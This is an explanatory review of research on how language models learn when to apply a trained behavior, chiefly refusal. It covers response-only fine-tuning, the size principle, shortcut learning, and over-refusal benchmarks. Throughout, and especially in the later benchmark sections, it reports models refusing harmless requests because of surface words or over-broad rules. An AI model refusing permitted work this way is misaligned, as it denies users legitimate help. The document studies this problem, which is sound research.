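# How language models infer when to apply a behavior that training shows without its trigger

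## What the training data leave out

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers shape its behavior with examples, such as refusals, answers that carry a medical caveat, and replies in the voice of a certain character. These examples show what to do, but often they neither show nor state when to do it. The condition under which a behavior appears is its trigger. A trained model always acts on some trigger, since it applies the behavior to some inputs and not to others. The trigger the model acts on (the inferred trigger) may differ from the one the developer wanted (the intended trigger).

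In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) trained Gemma-2-9B, a mid-sized Google model, on 1,000 ordinary assistant responses and 500 refusals of unsafe requests. They deleted the requests from both sets, so the training text contained only responses. When later given requests, the model refused 72% of unsafe ones and 20% of harmless ones with similar wording. A model trained without the 500 refusals refused 24% and 14%, respectively.

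The model refused selectively even though no training example paired a request with a refusal. Deleting the requests still left a little information about them, because many of the refusals name what they decline, such as explaining how to commit a crime or helping with harm to animals. However, a refusal to help with crime does not specify which future requests count as criminal.

### Two stages of training, two probabilities

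The introduction to Anthropic's *persona selection model* describes pretraining, the first stage of training, as learning to predict what comes next given the start of a document, such as a news article, a piece of code or a forum conversation. The resulting base model continues text, so it may well follow a request for a tiramisu recipe with a request for a cake recipe instead of an answer.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Usually each example pairs a request with a response, and special markers show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Some examples also include a system prompt, which is text that the developer places before the conversation to set a role or give standing instructions.

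Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, write out what changes when the requests disappear. Ordinary fine-tuning on k examples adjusts the model to make this average as small as possible:

(1/k) × Σ −log p(response | request)

Response-only training, which they and An and colleagues call response tuning, puts an empty string where the request stood:

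(1/k) × Σ −log p(response | empty string)

The overall probability of a response is p(response), and its probability after a particular request is p(response | request). A behavior has a trigger when p(response | request) depends on the request, as when a refusal is likely after some requests and unlikely after others. Response-only training never directly adjusts p(response | request).

It can change it all the same. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities on evidence, gives

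odds of refusal given the request = overall odds of refusal × p(request | refusal) / p(request | answer)

Suppose fine-tuning raises the share of refusals from one response in 1,000 to one in three, the share in the mixture that An and colleagues used. The overall odds of a refusal rise from 1:999 to 1:2, and by the same factor for every request. Suppose also that, in the text the base model learned from, requests for bomb instructions are 20 times as common before refusals as before answers, and requests for cake recipes are 20 times as rare. The chance of a refusal then rises from 2% to 91% for the bomb request but reaches only about 2% for the cake request. These ratios are invented, and a real network may not hold them fixed while training shifts the overall odds. But the arithmetic shows that training on p(response) alone can yield a sharp trigger if something earlier supplied the ratios.

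### Three kinds of omission

The most drastic way to leave the trigger out of training data is to delete the requests. The data of An and colleagues still contained both refusals and ordinary answers, but no longer linked any response to the request that called for it.

Data can also keep every request but lack contrast cases, which are inputs that closely resemble the trigger but should not get the behavior. In a set meant to teach refusal of bomb-making, a question about how to blow up a balloon would be a contrast case. If a developer trains a model only on a thousand unsafe requests, each paired with a refusal, the data contain no request that the model should answer, so refusing everything would fit them perfectly.

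Hewitt and colleagues ran similar experiments with harmless material. They trained models on a single task, such as writing poems from titles or Python code from short descriptions, and then gave them requests of all kinds. Nothing in the poetry data ruled out answering a request for a biography in verse, yet the models mostly kept to the style of their training on requests that resembled it and answered other requests normally. This observation about style comes from reading outputs, while the reported win rates measure general quality. A poetry-trained Llama-2-7B, a small Meta model, won 22.9% of comparisons against a version with ordinary fine-tuning, where 50% would mean equal quality. The untouched base model won 2.4%. A model trained only on chess games did no better than the base model, winning 2.1%.

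Finally, a developer may put an instruction in the system prompt, collect the responses it produces, delete the instruction and train on what is left. If the instruction said to add a caveat whenever a user mentions a medicine, the data still show caveats only on requests that mention one, and the model could in principle infer the rule. If it said only to answer in rhyme, its presence was the trigger, and deleting it leaves rhymed answers to requests that gave no reason for rhyme.

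These gaps are worth distinguishing because fixing one does not fix another. A developer who restores the missing requests to a dataset of only refusals still has no contrast cases, in which the model complies.

### Why positive examples leave the boundary open

A positive example shows the behavior where it belongs. Researchers studying language recognized the problem with positive examples long before anyone fine-tuned language models, because children hear mostly correct sentences and get little useful correction of their own mistakes. E. M. Gold, a pioneer of the mathematical theory of learning, traced the problem to guesses that are too broad. *Identification of Probabilities* (Vitányi and Chater, 2017) quotes his remark that if a learner guesses too large a language, "the sample will never tell you you're wrong". A child who thinks "dog" means any animal can hear people call dogs dogs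 for years without meeting a counterexample, whereas a child who thinks it means only poodles will meet one when someone calls a spaniel a dog.

Suppose a model is trained on refusals of requests about bombs, guns and poisons. Those refusals fit a rule against helping with weapons, a rule against helping with anything illegal, and a rule against answering at all. More examples of the same kind wouldn't rule out any of the three.

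Children do learn that cats are not dogs, however, so something must be able to rein in a wide guess. One reply to Gold is that a wide guess, though never contradicted, can become an implausible coincidence. If "dog" meant any animal, and people chose at random which animals to name, a hundred dogs in a row would be very odd. The size principle puts a number on the oddity. In the form that Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, give it, a hypothesis h picks out a set of |h| things. If the examples come at random from that set, each has probability 1/|h|, and n independent examples have probability

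P(data | h) = (1/|h|)^n

as long as all of them lie inside h. One example outside h brings the probability to zero. Multiplying by the prior, which is the probability that h had before any examples, and rescaling so that the results sum to one gives the probability of h after the examples.

A model might start with three hypotheses about when to refuse, each with the same prior probability. The narrowest covers 10 kinds of request, all about making weapons. The middle one covers 30 kinds of request for help with a crime, including those 10. The widest covers all 100 kinds of request that touch on danger or crime, including those 30. Every training example is a refused weapons request.

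| Examples seen | Narrowest (10 kinds) | Middle (30 kinds) | Widest (100 kinds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.8% | 23.3% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 89.2% | 9.9% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 96.3% | 3.6% | 0.1% |

The learner predicts the chance that a new request will be refused by adding up the probabilities of all the hypotheses that cover it. The two broader hypotheses cover a request for help forging a passport, but the narrowest does not, so the predicted chance of refusal is 30% after one example and under 4% after three. If the fourth example is a refused request about forgery, the probability of the narrowest hypothesis drops to zero and that of the middle one rises to 99%.

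The priors matter as much as the sizes of the hypotheses. Each example multiplies the odds in favor of the narrowest hypothesis over the widest by ten, so a learner that started at a thousand to one in favor of the widest would need three examples to reach even odds.

A related reply to Gold does not require random draws from a category. In *Language learning from positive evidence, reconsidered*, Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2013) consider a learner that prefers whichever hypothesis gives the shortest total description of the data, counting both the rule and the examples encoded under it. An event of probability p takes log2(1/p) bits to encode. In the refusal example, each request takes 3.3 bits under the narrowest hypothesis and 6.6 under the widest. If the narrow rule takes 20 more bits to state, its total description becomes the shorter one at the seventh example. The mathematical guarantee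 applies to an ideal learner that no computer can fully implement. Vitányi and Chater later proved that a learner that a computer can run will, with probability one, eventually settle on the right distribution, given independent draws from a suitably computable distribution. Their theorem does not specify in advance how many draws that will take.

### What the size principle assumes, and what fine-tuning does

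The 96% in the table assumes the examples were drawn at random from the true category, but training sets are seldom made that way. If a team writes only weapons examples because it had a list of weapons, the absence of forgery examples is not evidence about the intended trigger. Every hypothesis that fits the examples then predicts them equally well, so the three hypotheses each stay at one third after three examples or three thousand. Near-duplicates cause a milder version of this problem, since 500 rewordings of 20 requests are closer to 20 independent examples than to 500.

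There is fair evidence that human judgments follow the principle. Peterson and Griffiths estimated how much weight people give to shared features when judging how similar two things are, and found that features belonging to fewer things usually weigh more. The correlation between the number of things that have a feature and the feature's weight averaged −0.43 and −0.63 in two groups of word datasets, and about −0.42 for photographs, although the strength of the effect varied a good deal between datasets for no clear reason. They also describe an earlier derivation, by Navarro and Perfors, in which the principle holds without random sampling, though this work too concerns people rather than language models.

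Fine-tuning faces a more basic obstacle than biased sampling. The size principle compares hypotheses by how probable they make the requests, but ordinary fine-tuning computes its loss, the number that training minimizes, on the response alone. A model that refuses weapons requests, a model that refuses all crime-related requests and a model that refuses everything can each assign probability 1 to the refusal in every training example, which gives each a loss of −log 1, or zero. More examples of the same kind would not distinguish between them.

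*Differential Use of Implicit Negative Evidence in Generative and Discriminative Language Learning* (Hsu and Griffiths, 2009) showed that learners can treat the same missing example differently, using a small artificial language with four verbs and three word orders. One verb appeared 18 times in one order, six times in another with the label "ungrammatical", and never in the third. A statistical model of which sentences occur classified the missing combination as ungrammatical. A model that learned only to predict the label from the sentence classified it as grammatical, because the verb and the word order had each appeared mostly in grammatical sentences and the absence of the combination carried no information. Human learners split the same way, depending on how the experimenters presented the task. Applying this result about grammar to fine-tuning is an extrapolation, but ordinary fine-tuning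 has the same form as the label predictor because it models the output given the input, not the input itself.

The learning procedure and the network it starts from therefore determine which of the equally well-fitting boundaries the model learns. Gradient descent, the procedure behind fine-tuning, starts from the pretrained network and changes its internal numbers in small steps that lower the loss, stopping after a set amount of training. It doesn't compare candidate boundaries by size, so the boundary it reaches may be as narrow as the size principle implies or much wider. The poetry-trained models learned a fairly sensible boundary without contrast cases to teach it.

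### Four views of where the trigger comes from

One view is that models learn the trigger in pretraining. The base model can already distinguish requests that people tend to refuse from requests they tend to answer, and fine-tuning only makes refusals likely enough to appear. Another view is that models learn surface cues, which are words or formats that accompany the trigger in training without being part of it. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) uses this to explain false refusals, such as declining to say how to blow up a balloon. A third view builds on *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), which proposes that post-training draws out and refines a persona the model had already learned to simulate. On this view, a behavior should appear wherever that persona would show it. Finally, models may infer from many examples a condition that no single example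 contains, and later act on it when the prompt doesn't state it.

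## The view that pretraining already contains the trigger

According to the pretraining view, a base model has already been trained on enough requests and responses to learn when a behavior appears, and fine-tuning only makes the behavior more common.

This view is related to a broader claim, the superficial alignment hypothesis. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) describes the hypothesis as the claim that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training picks the format to use with users. Critics reply that the hypothesis is incomplete because performance on many tasks keeps rising through a good deal of further training. The claim about triggers is narrower and could hold even if the critics are right, since a model might need almost no further training to recognize a dangerous request, although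 it needs a lot to get better at mathematics.

The strongest case for the view comes from the 2024 studies by Hewitt and colleagues and by An and colleagues. Their models are small and rather old by now, with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

### Training on the responses alone

Hewitt and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a base model on LIMA, a dataset of 1,030 carefully chosen requests with good responses. They trained one copy on the request-response pairs and the other on the responses alone, with the user turn left empty. Both copies answered the requests in AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which another language model picks the better of two responses, with a correction for length. Over five training runs, the response-only copy of Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of comparisons against the copy trained on pairs, while the original base model won 2.4%. With OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute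 for AI, the figures were 43.7% and 4.7%.

A response that ignored the request would usually lose such a comparison, so the response-only models' answers must mostly have fit the requests. The training text still contained markers with the words "user" and "assistant", which might have helped by suggesting a conversation. But when Hewitt and colleagues replaced those words with the letters A and B, response-only Llama-2-7B still won 41.8% of its comparisons.

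Some responses also begin by restating the request, which restores part of the deleted text. GPT-4 found 99 such responses in LIMA and rewrote them without the restatement. OLMo-7B trained on the edited set had a 43.3% win rate, though the runs varied more than before. This check covers only openings, and a good answer about reasons to be vegetarian still makes its question easy to guess. Deleting the requests therefore removes less information than it may seem to. Even so, the models could respond to requests although fine-tuning never trained them to produce a response from a request.

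### What the base model already ranks correctly

Pretraining may teach a model which response fits a request, yet base models answer badly. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that this is because a base model gives the right response a higher probability than a wrong one, but gives an even higher probability to text that isn't a response at all, such as another question. Raising the probability of responses in general would then be enough to make the model produce the right one.

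To see whether base models do prefer the right response, they drew pairs of requests at random from another dataset, Alpaca, and checked whether

p(response | request) > p(response′ | request)

where response′ is the good answer to the other request. Guessing would get this right half the time. The Llama-2-7B base model got it right 80.4% of the time, and the version fine-tuned on LIMA pairs 77.4%. For OLMo-7B the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. Fine-tuning on pairs had added nothing to this ability.

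The formula compares the probabilities of whole responses, which shrink with every added word. A short irrelevant answer can therefore score higher than a long correct one, so 80% may understate how well the base model matches answers to requests. However, the test is too easy to settle the question of triggers. A tiramisu recipe shares many words with a request for tiramisu, but a refusal to explain how to blow up a building could, with hardly any rewording, follow a question about blowing up a balloon. A model could pass the ranking test without being able to distinguish the building request from the balloon request.

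### An adapter made of three rules

Fine-tuning doesn't even have to supply a good range of responses, since the models trained only on poems could also answer other requests. To see how little would do, Hewitt and colleagues replaced training with rules they wrote by hand. The base model gives each possible next token w (a word or piece of a word) a probability given the text so far, x. The rules give it another, and the adapted model multiplies the two:

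p_adapted(w | x) = p_base(w | x) × p_rules(w | x) / Z(x)

Each rule raises or lowers a token's score. A score of s multiplies the token's probability by e^s, and Z(x) then rescales the products so they add up to one.

One rule makes responses end sooner by adding 0.06 to the score of the end-of-response marker for every token already written. After 100 tokens it has added 6, which multiplies the marker's odds by about 400. Another rule discourages repetition by subtracting 1.5 from the score of any token already used, which cuts that token's probability to a little over a fifth of what it was. The third rule adjusts the scores of 15 tokens by amounts that stay the same at every step. List symbols, heading symbols and the exclamation mark gain 1, while angle brackets and words such as "I", "We" and "should" lose between 3 and 6.

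With these rules, Llama-2-7B won 24.4% of comparisons against the model trained on pairs, about ten times the base model's rate. The win rate fell to 10.4% without the ending rule, 14.3% without the repetition rule and 16.3% without the 15 fixed changes. Hewitt and colleagues had tuned the weights by hand on 56 separate requests, but the answers still weren't very good. They print three answers and call only one of them, an explanation of kickball, really good.

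The rules don't describe what a good answer to any request would be. They do depend partly on the request, because the published code applies the repetition penalty to the words of the request as well as those of the response. But a penalty for repeating a question's words can't teach the model how to answer it, so that ability has to come from the base model.

Hewitt and colleagues penalized "I", "We" and "should" because they found that base models used these words to refuse requests they should have answered. The penalty lowers the score of such openings by the same amount after every request, harmful or not, so the base model determines which refusals disappear. Refusal training on responses alone would instead raise the score of refusals after every request, and the base model would determine which refusals appear.

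### The mechanism as multiplication

The earlier calculation with Bayes' rule raised the odds of a refusal by one factor for every request. It extends to any response y to a request x. Suppose training changes how common each response is overall, from p(y) to p′(y), but not what sort of request tends to come before it. Let r(y) = p′(y)/p(y) be the factor by which training made the response more common. Then

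p′(y | x) = p(y | x) × r(y) / Σ p(y′ | x) × r(y′)

with the sum running over all possible responses. The factor r(y) depends on the response and not on the request. Any difference between requests comes from p(y | x), which the base model supplied.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a base model's odds of refusing are 1:5 on harmful requests and 1:50 on harmless requests with similar wording. Training then multiplies these odds by the same factor on every request.

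| Factor on the odds of refusal | Harmful requests refused | Harmless lookalikes refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (base model) | 17% | 2% |
| 5 | 50% | 9% |
| 20 | 80% | 29% |
| 500 | 99% | 91% |

In every row, the odds of refusing a harmful request are ten times the odds of refusing a harmless one, as they were before training. So although the model refuses 80% of harmful requests and answers most harmless ones at a factor of 20, it hasn't become better at telling them apart. A developer who adds more refusals moves down the table, but the ratio stays the same. If the view is right in this simple form, any training that raises refusals without showing where they belong will also raise false refusals.

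Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, produced something close to the last row without any training. They used Olmo-3-7B, a newer base model, and XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe requests and 250 safe ones in similar language. Without a forced opening, the model refused 56.3% of the unsafe requests and 5.5% of the safe ones. They then forced every response to begin with "I'm sorry" and let the model write the rest, which in the formula means setting r(y) to zero for every response with a different opening. The model now refused 99.4% of unsafe requests and 89.1% of safe ones. The newly refused requests included how to kill (that is, stop) a Python process, a question the model had answered in all eight unforced attempts.

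Some evidence suggests that real training works largely through such openings. Wang and colleagues compared the base model Olmo-3-7B with a version trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. They gave both models the same partial responses and measured how much their next-token predictions differed. The predictions differed most at the first two positions and only slightly after that. Training had raised the probability of one opening, a period and a blank line followed by "Okay", from 0.14 to 0.65. When the base model continued openings written by the trained model, it was about as accurate as the trained model.

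This fits the multiplication picture well. However, mathematics problems all call for much the same kind of opening, so the experiment couldn't show whether training raises the likelihood of an opening equally for requests that call for different openings, which is the question that matters for a trigger.

### Refusals learned without requests

An and colleagues tested the view directly on refusals, using the response-only training described earlier. They used Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral. They added 100, 200 or 500 refusals, each with an explanation, to 1,000 ordinary responses from one of three datasets.

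The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B with the LIMA responses. The last column is the odds of refusing a harmful request divided by the odds of refusing a harmless one, so a higher number means the model distinguishes more sharply between the two.

| Training | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses only, no refusals added | 38% | 12% | 4.5 |
| Responses only, refusals added | 85% | 29% | 14 |
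| Requests and responses, refusals added | 77% | 13% | 22 |

The model trained without any requests refused more harmful requests than the model trained on pairs, but it also wrongly refused more than twice as many harmless ones. So far, these results match the multiplication's prediction that false refusals rise along with the wanted ones.

But the odds of refusal didn't rise by the same factor for both kinds of request. They rose about ninefold for harmful requests, from 0.61 to 5.7, and threefold for harmless ones, from 0.14 to 0.41. If the ninefold increase had applied to both, the model would have refused 56% of the harmless requests rather than 29%. For the Gemma-2-9B results given earlier, the factors are about 8 and 1.5. Training therefore affected refusals more selectively than a single factor for all requests would.

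This could mean that response-only training sharpened the boundary, and that the base model's knowledge was only part of the explanation. But the gap has other possible explanations that are consistent with the view.

"Refusal" covers many different responses, and r(y) can differ among them. The effect of training on a given request depends on the average of r(y) over the base model's possible refusals, weighted by their probability. Many of the training refusals name the harm they decline to help with. Suppose training makes harm-naming refusals 12 times as likely and all other refusals twice as likely. If harm-naming refusals make up 70% of the base model's refusals of a harmful request, the average factor is 0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 2 = 9. If they make up only 10% of its refusals of a harmless request, the average is 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 2 = 3. These numbers were invented to match the results, so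 they show only that refusals can increase more for harmful requests than for harmless ones even when r(y) never depends on the request.

The gap could also come from how An and colleagues measured refusals. Their models always wrote the most probable next token, so 38% is the share of requests refused, not an average probability of refusal. Suppose a model refuses a request whenever the odds of refusal exceed one. Multiplying all the odds by the same factor then adds refusals only for requests that were already near that threshold, and one test set may have more of those than another. If the logarithms of the odds follow a logistic (bell-shaped) distribution in both sets, but are twice as spread out among the harmless requests, a single factor can raise the measured odds of refusal threefold for the harmless requests and ninefold for the other set. Nobody has measured the spread, so we can't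 tell from the factors of 9 and 3 whether the simple mechanism is wrong.

Including the requests in training made surprisingly little difference to how selectively refusals increased. In training on request-response pairs, adding refusals multiplied the odds of refusal by about 9.5 on harmful requests and 2.3 on harmless ones, compared with 9 and 3 in response-only training. These factors imply that, before any refusals were added, the model trained on pairs wrongly refused only around 6% of harmless requests, compared with 12% for the response-only model. Much of its advantage in avoiding false refusals therefore seems to have come from seeing ordinary requests with ordinary answers, and less from seeing which requests were refused.

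### Where the results are weak

The Llama result is one of the better ones. Mistral trained with the LIMA responses refused 24% of harmful requests with no added refusals in the data, 60% with 100, 45% with 200 and 41% with 500. Between 100 and 500 added refusals, the odds of a refusal in the training mixture rose fivefold, from 1:10 to 1:2, but the model's odds of refusing a harmful request fell by about half. The multiplication cannot account for that drop. Gemma-2-2B trained with the same responses refused about a quarter of harmful requests however many refusals An and colleagues added.

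An inability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones doesn't easily explain the Gemma-2-2B result. A small base model with that problem should refuse more of both as refusals become more common, but Gemma-2-2B's refusals of harmful requests hardly changed. The model may have learned to refuse after an empty user turn, the only context it saw in training, with little effect on its responses to actual requests. The idealization assumes that any change training makes to p(y) carries over fully to every p(y | x), but gradient descent doesn't guarantee this.

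The results without added refusals fit the view better. After response-only training on ordinary responses, models refused 18% to 43% of harmful requests, depending on the model and the dataset. Most of that behavior presumably came from pretraining, since the data had no added refusals.

An and colleagues also tested prompting, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. URIAL, an earlier method, uses a short preamble and a few example exchanges to get a base model to act as an assistant. Their variant, URIAL-R, keeps the example responses but drops the requests. The main findings still held, and base models could both answer requests and refuse unsafe ones without seeing any example requests. This is weaker evidence than the fine-tuning results because the preamble permits the model to refuse, so pretraining isn't the only possible source of the refusals.

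No one seems to have directly replicated response-only training on newer base models. The nearest later work is *Instruction-Free Tuning of Large Vision Language Models for Medical Instruction Following* (2026), which describes training models on medical images without any text instructions. Those models had already learned to follow instructions, so their success can't show what pretraining alone provides.

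### Whether the pretraining data contained chat transcripts

One objection to all this evidence is that "pretraining" may already have included assistant training. ChatGPT output has accumulated on the web since November 2022, and some developers deliberately mix requests and responses into their pretraining data. If a base model has seen thousands of examples of chatbots refusing harmful requests, it has been trained on such requests even if a small fine-tuning set leaves them out.

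Hewitt and colleagues included OLMo-7B because its developers hadn't intentionally put instruction data into pretraining. Response-only training worked as well on it as on Llama-2-7B. However, its pretraining data could still have included transcripts that came in with the web pages.

An and colleagues ran a similar check on OLMo and got a more mixed result. The response-only model won 37% of comparisons against the model trained on pairs, and it refused 68% of harmful requests, compared with 97% for the other model. With Llama-3.1-8B, the response-only model had refused more than its counterpart. One possible explanation is that a base model pretrained on less chat-like text benefits more from seeing the requests. If so, such text accounts for part of the Llama result. But OLMo and Llama differ in many other ways, including general ability.

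Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Base LLMs refuse too*, gave 100 harmful requests to each of three base models. On average, the base models refused 48% of harmful requests and 3% of harmless ones, while their chat versions refused 90% and 3%. One of the base models, LLaMA 1 7B, refused about half of the harmful requests. Its web data all predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and so probably contain few chatbot transcripts, which suggests that base models can learn to refuse selectively without them.

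However, LLaMA 1's refusals tended to be short and blunt, while the chat model built from it gave long moral explanations. When Kissane and colleagues pushed the base model toward refusing by altering its internal activity, it often claimed that it didn't understand the request or couldn't carry it out. A follow-up check, reported in the discussion below the article, found that Pythia-12B, which was trained on a public text collection called the Pile, refused 13% of harmful requests. With a system prompt describing a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, again often claiming to be incapable. These checks can't rule out that a base model produces "I can't do that" after a harmful request for reasons that have little to do with harm.

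The same discussion raises doubts about the other two models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B. Gemma's developers filtered unsafe text out of its pretraining data, and the developers of Qwen 2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, added synthetic text and instruction data to theirs. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that base models already contain the internal signal that separates harmful from harmless requests in their chat versions, but this also doesn't show what kind of text produced the signal.

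The objection is partly right for Olmo-3-7B. Wang and colleagues collected 1,800 documents from the model's training sources that contain a paragraph beginning with "I'm sorry", "I cannot" or "As an AI". When they forced the model to open with an apology, its internal activity moved toward the activity that such documents produce. This is consistent with the pretraining view, which is only that the trigger was there before fine-tuning. But the view becomes less striking, because some of that earlier text already showed when an assistant refuses.

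### Changing the pretraining data

If the trigger comes from pretraining, editing the pretraining data should change it. Wang and colleagues tested this for reasoning rather than refusal. They trained two copies of a version of Olmo-3-7B saved before mid-training, a later stage of training on text. The first copy trained on a mixture of 10 billion tokens in which "Okay" opens most of the worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. The second trained on the same mixture with every "okay" replaced by "chicken". When forced to open responses with "Chicken", the first copy got 2.4% right on a set of mathematics problems, and the second got 37.2%. The second copy did about as well when forced to open with "Okay", and in other contexts it still used "chicken" for the bird. So pretraining alone can attach a behavior to an arbitrary word and limit the effect to the right contexts.

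Developers have tried to put the intended trigger for refusals into pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes a dataset of dialogues in which an assistant declines a request and explains why, rewritten from web pages that a classifier had rated as significantly harmful. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports on base models whose pretraining text included regular reflections on safety. Before any fine-tuning, a set of attacks succeeded 9.9% of the time against the ordinary base model, and 2.9% and 1.0% of the time against two versions trained with reflections.

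Putting a trigger into pretraining doesn't guarantee that the model learns the intended one. *Beyond Safe Data* also reports mistakes by SafeLM, another model pretrained for safety. SafeLM refused to describe a trip to Japan in the style of Shakespeare because the style was "not appropriate", and it refused to design an advertisement for diapers because it wouldn't help with anything about children's products. In the second case, SafeLM seems to have learned to refuse requests related to children in general, while its developers presumably wanted it to refuse those involving harm to children.

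A small change to pretraining may also have no visible effect after fine-tuning on many paired examples. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six copies of a partly trained model with a billion parameters and trained each on a different final 500 million tokens, about 1% of the amount the model had already been trained on. One copy got ordinary web text and another got text about safety, with harmful scenarios, unsafe drafts and critiques of them. All six then got the same fine-tuning on 100,000 examples, some of them refusals. Afterward the safety copy refused harmful requests no more often than the web copy.

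The difference came back when Lu and colleagues trained the copies further on pairs of better and worse responses to general requests. Refusals then fell by 32 percentage points in the web copy and 24 in the safety copy, averaged over three sets of harmful requests. On the unsafe requests in XSTest, they fell by 52 and 36 points. The safety copy's advantage depended on the safety text coming last in pretraining, and it nearly disappeared when the final stretch made up a much smaller share of the total.

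These figures cover only harmful requests, so the safety copy may have kept a stronger tendency to refuse without being better at distinguishing which requests to refuse. They still count against the strongest version of the view, in which fine-tuning only reveals a boundary the model learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning on 100,000 paired examples brought models with different final pretraining data to nearly the same refusal rate, and the influence of that data showed only when later training began to reverse the effects of fine-tuning.

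## The view that models learn surface cues

Ordinary fine-tuning shows a model the wording of the requests it should refuse, which response-only training leaves out. According to the surface-cue view, a model ties a behavior to whatever feature of the input most easily predicts it, often a word or phrase. Machine-learning researchers call this shortcut learning, where a model relies on a feature that works on its training examples but isn't the one the developer intended.

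An easy cue can win even when the right one predicts the behavior equally well. Suppose a simple model gives each request

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

and refuses with probability 1/(1 + e^−score). Let x₁ stand for a dangerous word and x₂ for harmful intent. Every refused request in training has both and every answered request has neither, so the model could learn to refuse from either one. But suppose the word registers more strongly, with x₁ = 3 when it is present and x₂ = 1 when the intent is. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the size of its feature, so weights that start at zero stay in a ratio of 3 to 1. A feature adds its weight times its size to the score, so the word adds nine times as much as the intent. If training ends with b = −3 and the two features together adding 8, the model behaves like this:

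| Request | Dangerous word | Harmful intent | Score | Chance of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to blow up a house | yes | yes | 5.0 | 99.3% |
| How to blow up a balloon | yes | no | 4.2 | 98.5% |
| A harmful request in mild words | no | yes | −2.2 | 10% |
| How to bake a cake | no | no | −3.0 | 5% |

The numbers are invented, and a language model is far more complicated than this example. But the view implies that a model will wrongly refuse some harmless requests and comply with some harmful ones because they lack the usual words. Research has concentrated on false refusals.

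### Benchmarks of harmless lookalikes

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) wrote the safe questions in the *XSTest* benchmark by hand, 25 of each of ten types. Some use a word with two meanings (where to buy a can of coke) or a figure of speech (killing time at the airport). Others pair a violent verb with a harmless object, ask about violence in a video game, or ask for the definition of a crime. They then wrote unsafe versions by changing as few words as possible, so that "kill a Python process" became "kill a person". The unsafe versions help identify models that score well on the safe questions only because they answer everything.

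The chat version of Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 22%. Röttger and colleagues attributed such refusals to "lexical overfitting", or oversensitivity to certain words. Two of their findings don't fit that explanation well. When they removed the model's standard system prompt, full refusals fell to 14%, although the questions and the model's weights stayed the same. The model also usually recognized a safe setting but refused anyway. When asked how to kill someone in the game Call of Duty, it replied that it couldn't give such advice for a video game or for real life, so it had processed more than the word "kill".

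Shi, Wang and colleagues built OKTest for *Navigating the OverKill in Large Language Models* (2024), starting with a list of over a thousand sensitive words. They had GPT-4 write safe questions containing these words and checked the results by hand, which left 300 test questions. In early 2024, three sizes of Llama 2 refused 46% to 57% of the questions, and GPT-4 refused 15%.

Shi and colleagues also looked for the shortcut inside two models. They asked each model to classify sentences as safe or unsafe and estimated how much the answer depended on attention to the harmful word. Attention to "kill" mattered about equally in a question about killing a person and one about killing a Python process. They took this as evidence of a shortcut, but a model that understood both questions would also have to use the word "kill" in both. The evidence would be stronger if the rest of the sentence had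 made no difference to the answer.

### False refusals in current models

By August 2026, the older benchmarks had become too easy for commercial models. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, ran thousands of benchmark prompts once on each of six models. Jordan counted a response as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies both labeled it a refusal. The table shows the percentage of prompts each model refused. The first four columns are for harmless prompts and the last is for harmful ones.

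| Model | XSTest | OKTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject | StrongREJECT (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 6.2 | 15.7 | 80.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 32.8 | 45.2 | 97.8 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8 | 0.3 | 9.9 | 26.3 | 82.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 0.3 | 25.9 | 36.7 | 97.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 1.0 | 19.3 | 27.1 | 97.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 0.3 | 7.0 | 15.2 | 94.9 |

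On XSTest, 0.4% is a single question, but the same models still refuse many of the harmless prompts in newer and harder collections. *SSP-Bench* (2026) found a weak negative correlation (−0.16) between models' results on XSTest and on a newly generated over-refusal test. Developers have had three years to train on questions like those in XSTest, and a low score there is now little evidence of how models handle other requests.

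*SSP-Bench* also reports a correlation of 0.84 between models' refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts, which fits the idea that models differ mainly in their overall tendency to refuse. Jordan's figures show that this isn't the only difference. Gemini 3 Flash and Haiku 4.5 refused similar shares of the harmful requests, but Haiku 4.5 refused nearly five times as many of the harmless ones in OR-Bench-Hard.

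False refusals are especially common in some specialist fields. In *RefusalBench* (2026), three models refused more than half of the biological research prompts that were written to be plainly legitimate. GPT-5.5 refused 58% of the legitimate prompts and 52% of the borderline ones, whereas a model that judged risk well would refuse the borderline prompts more often.

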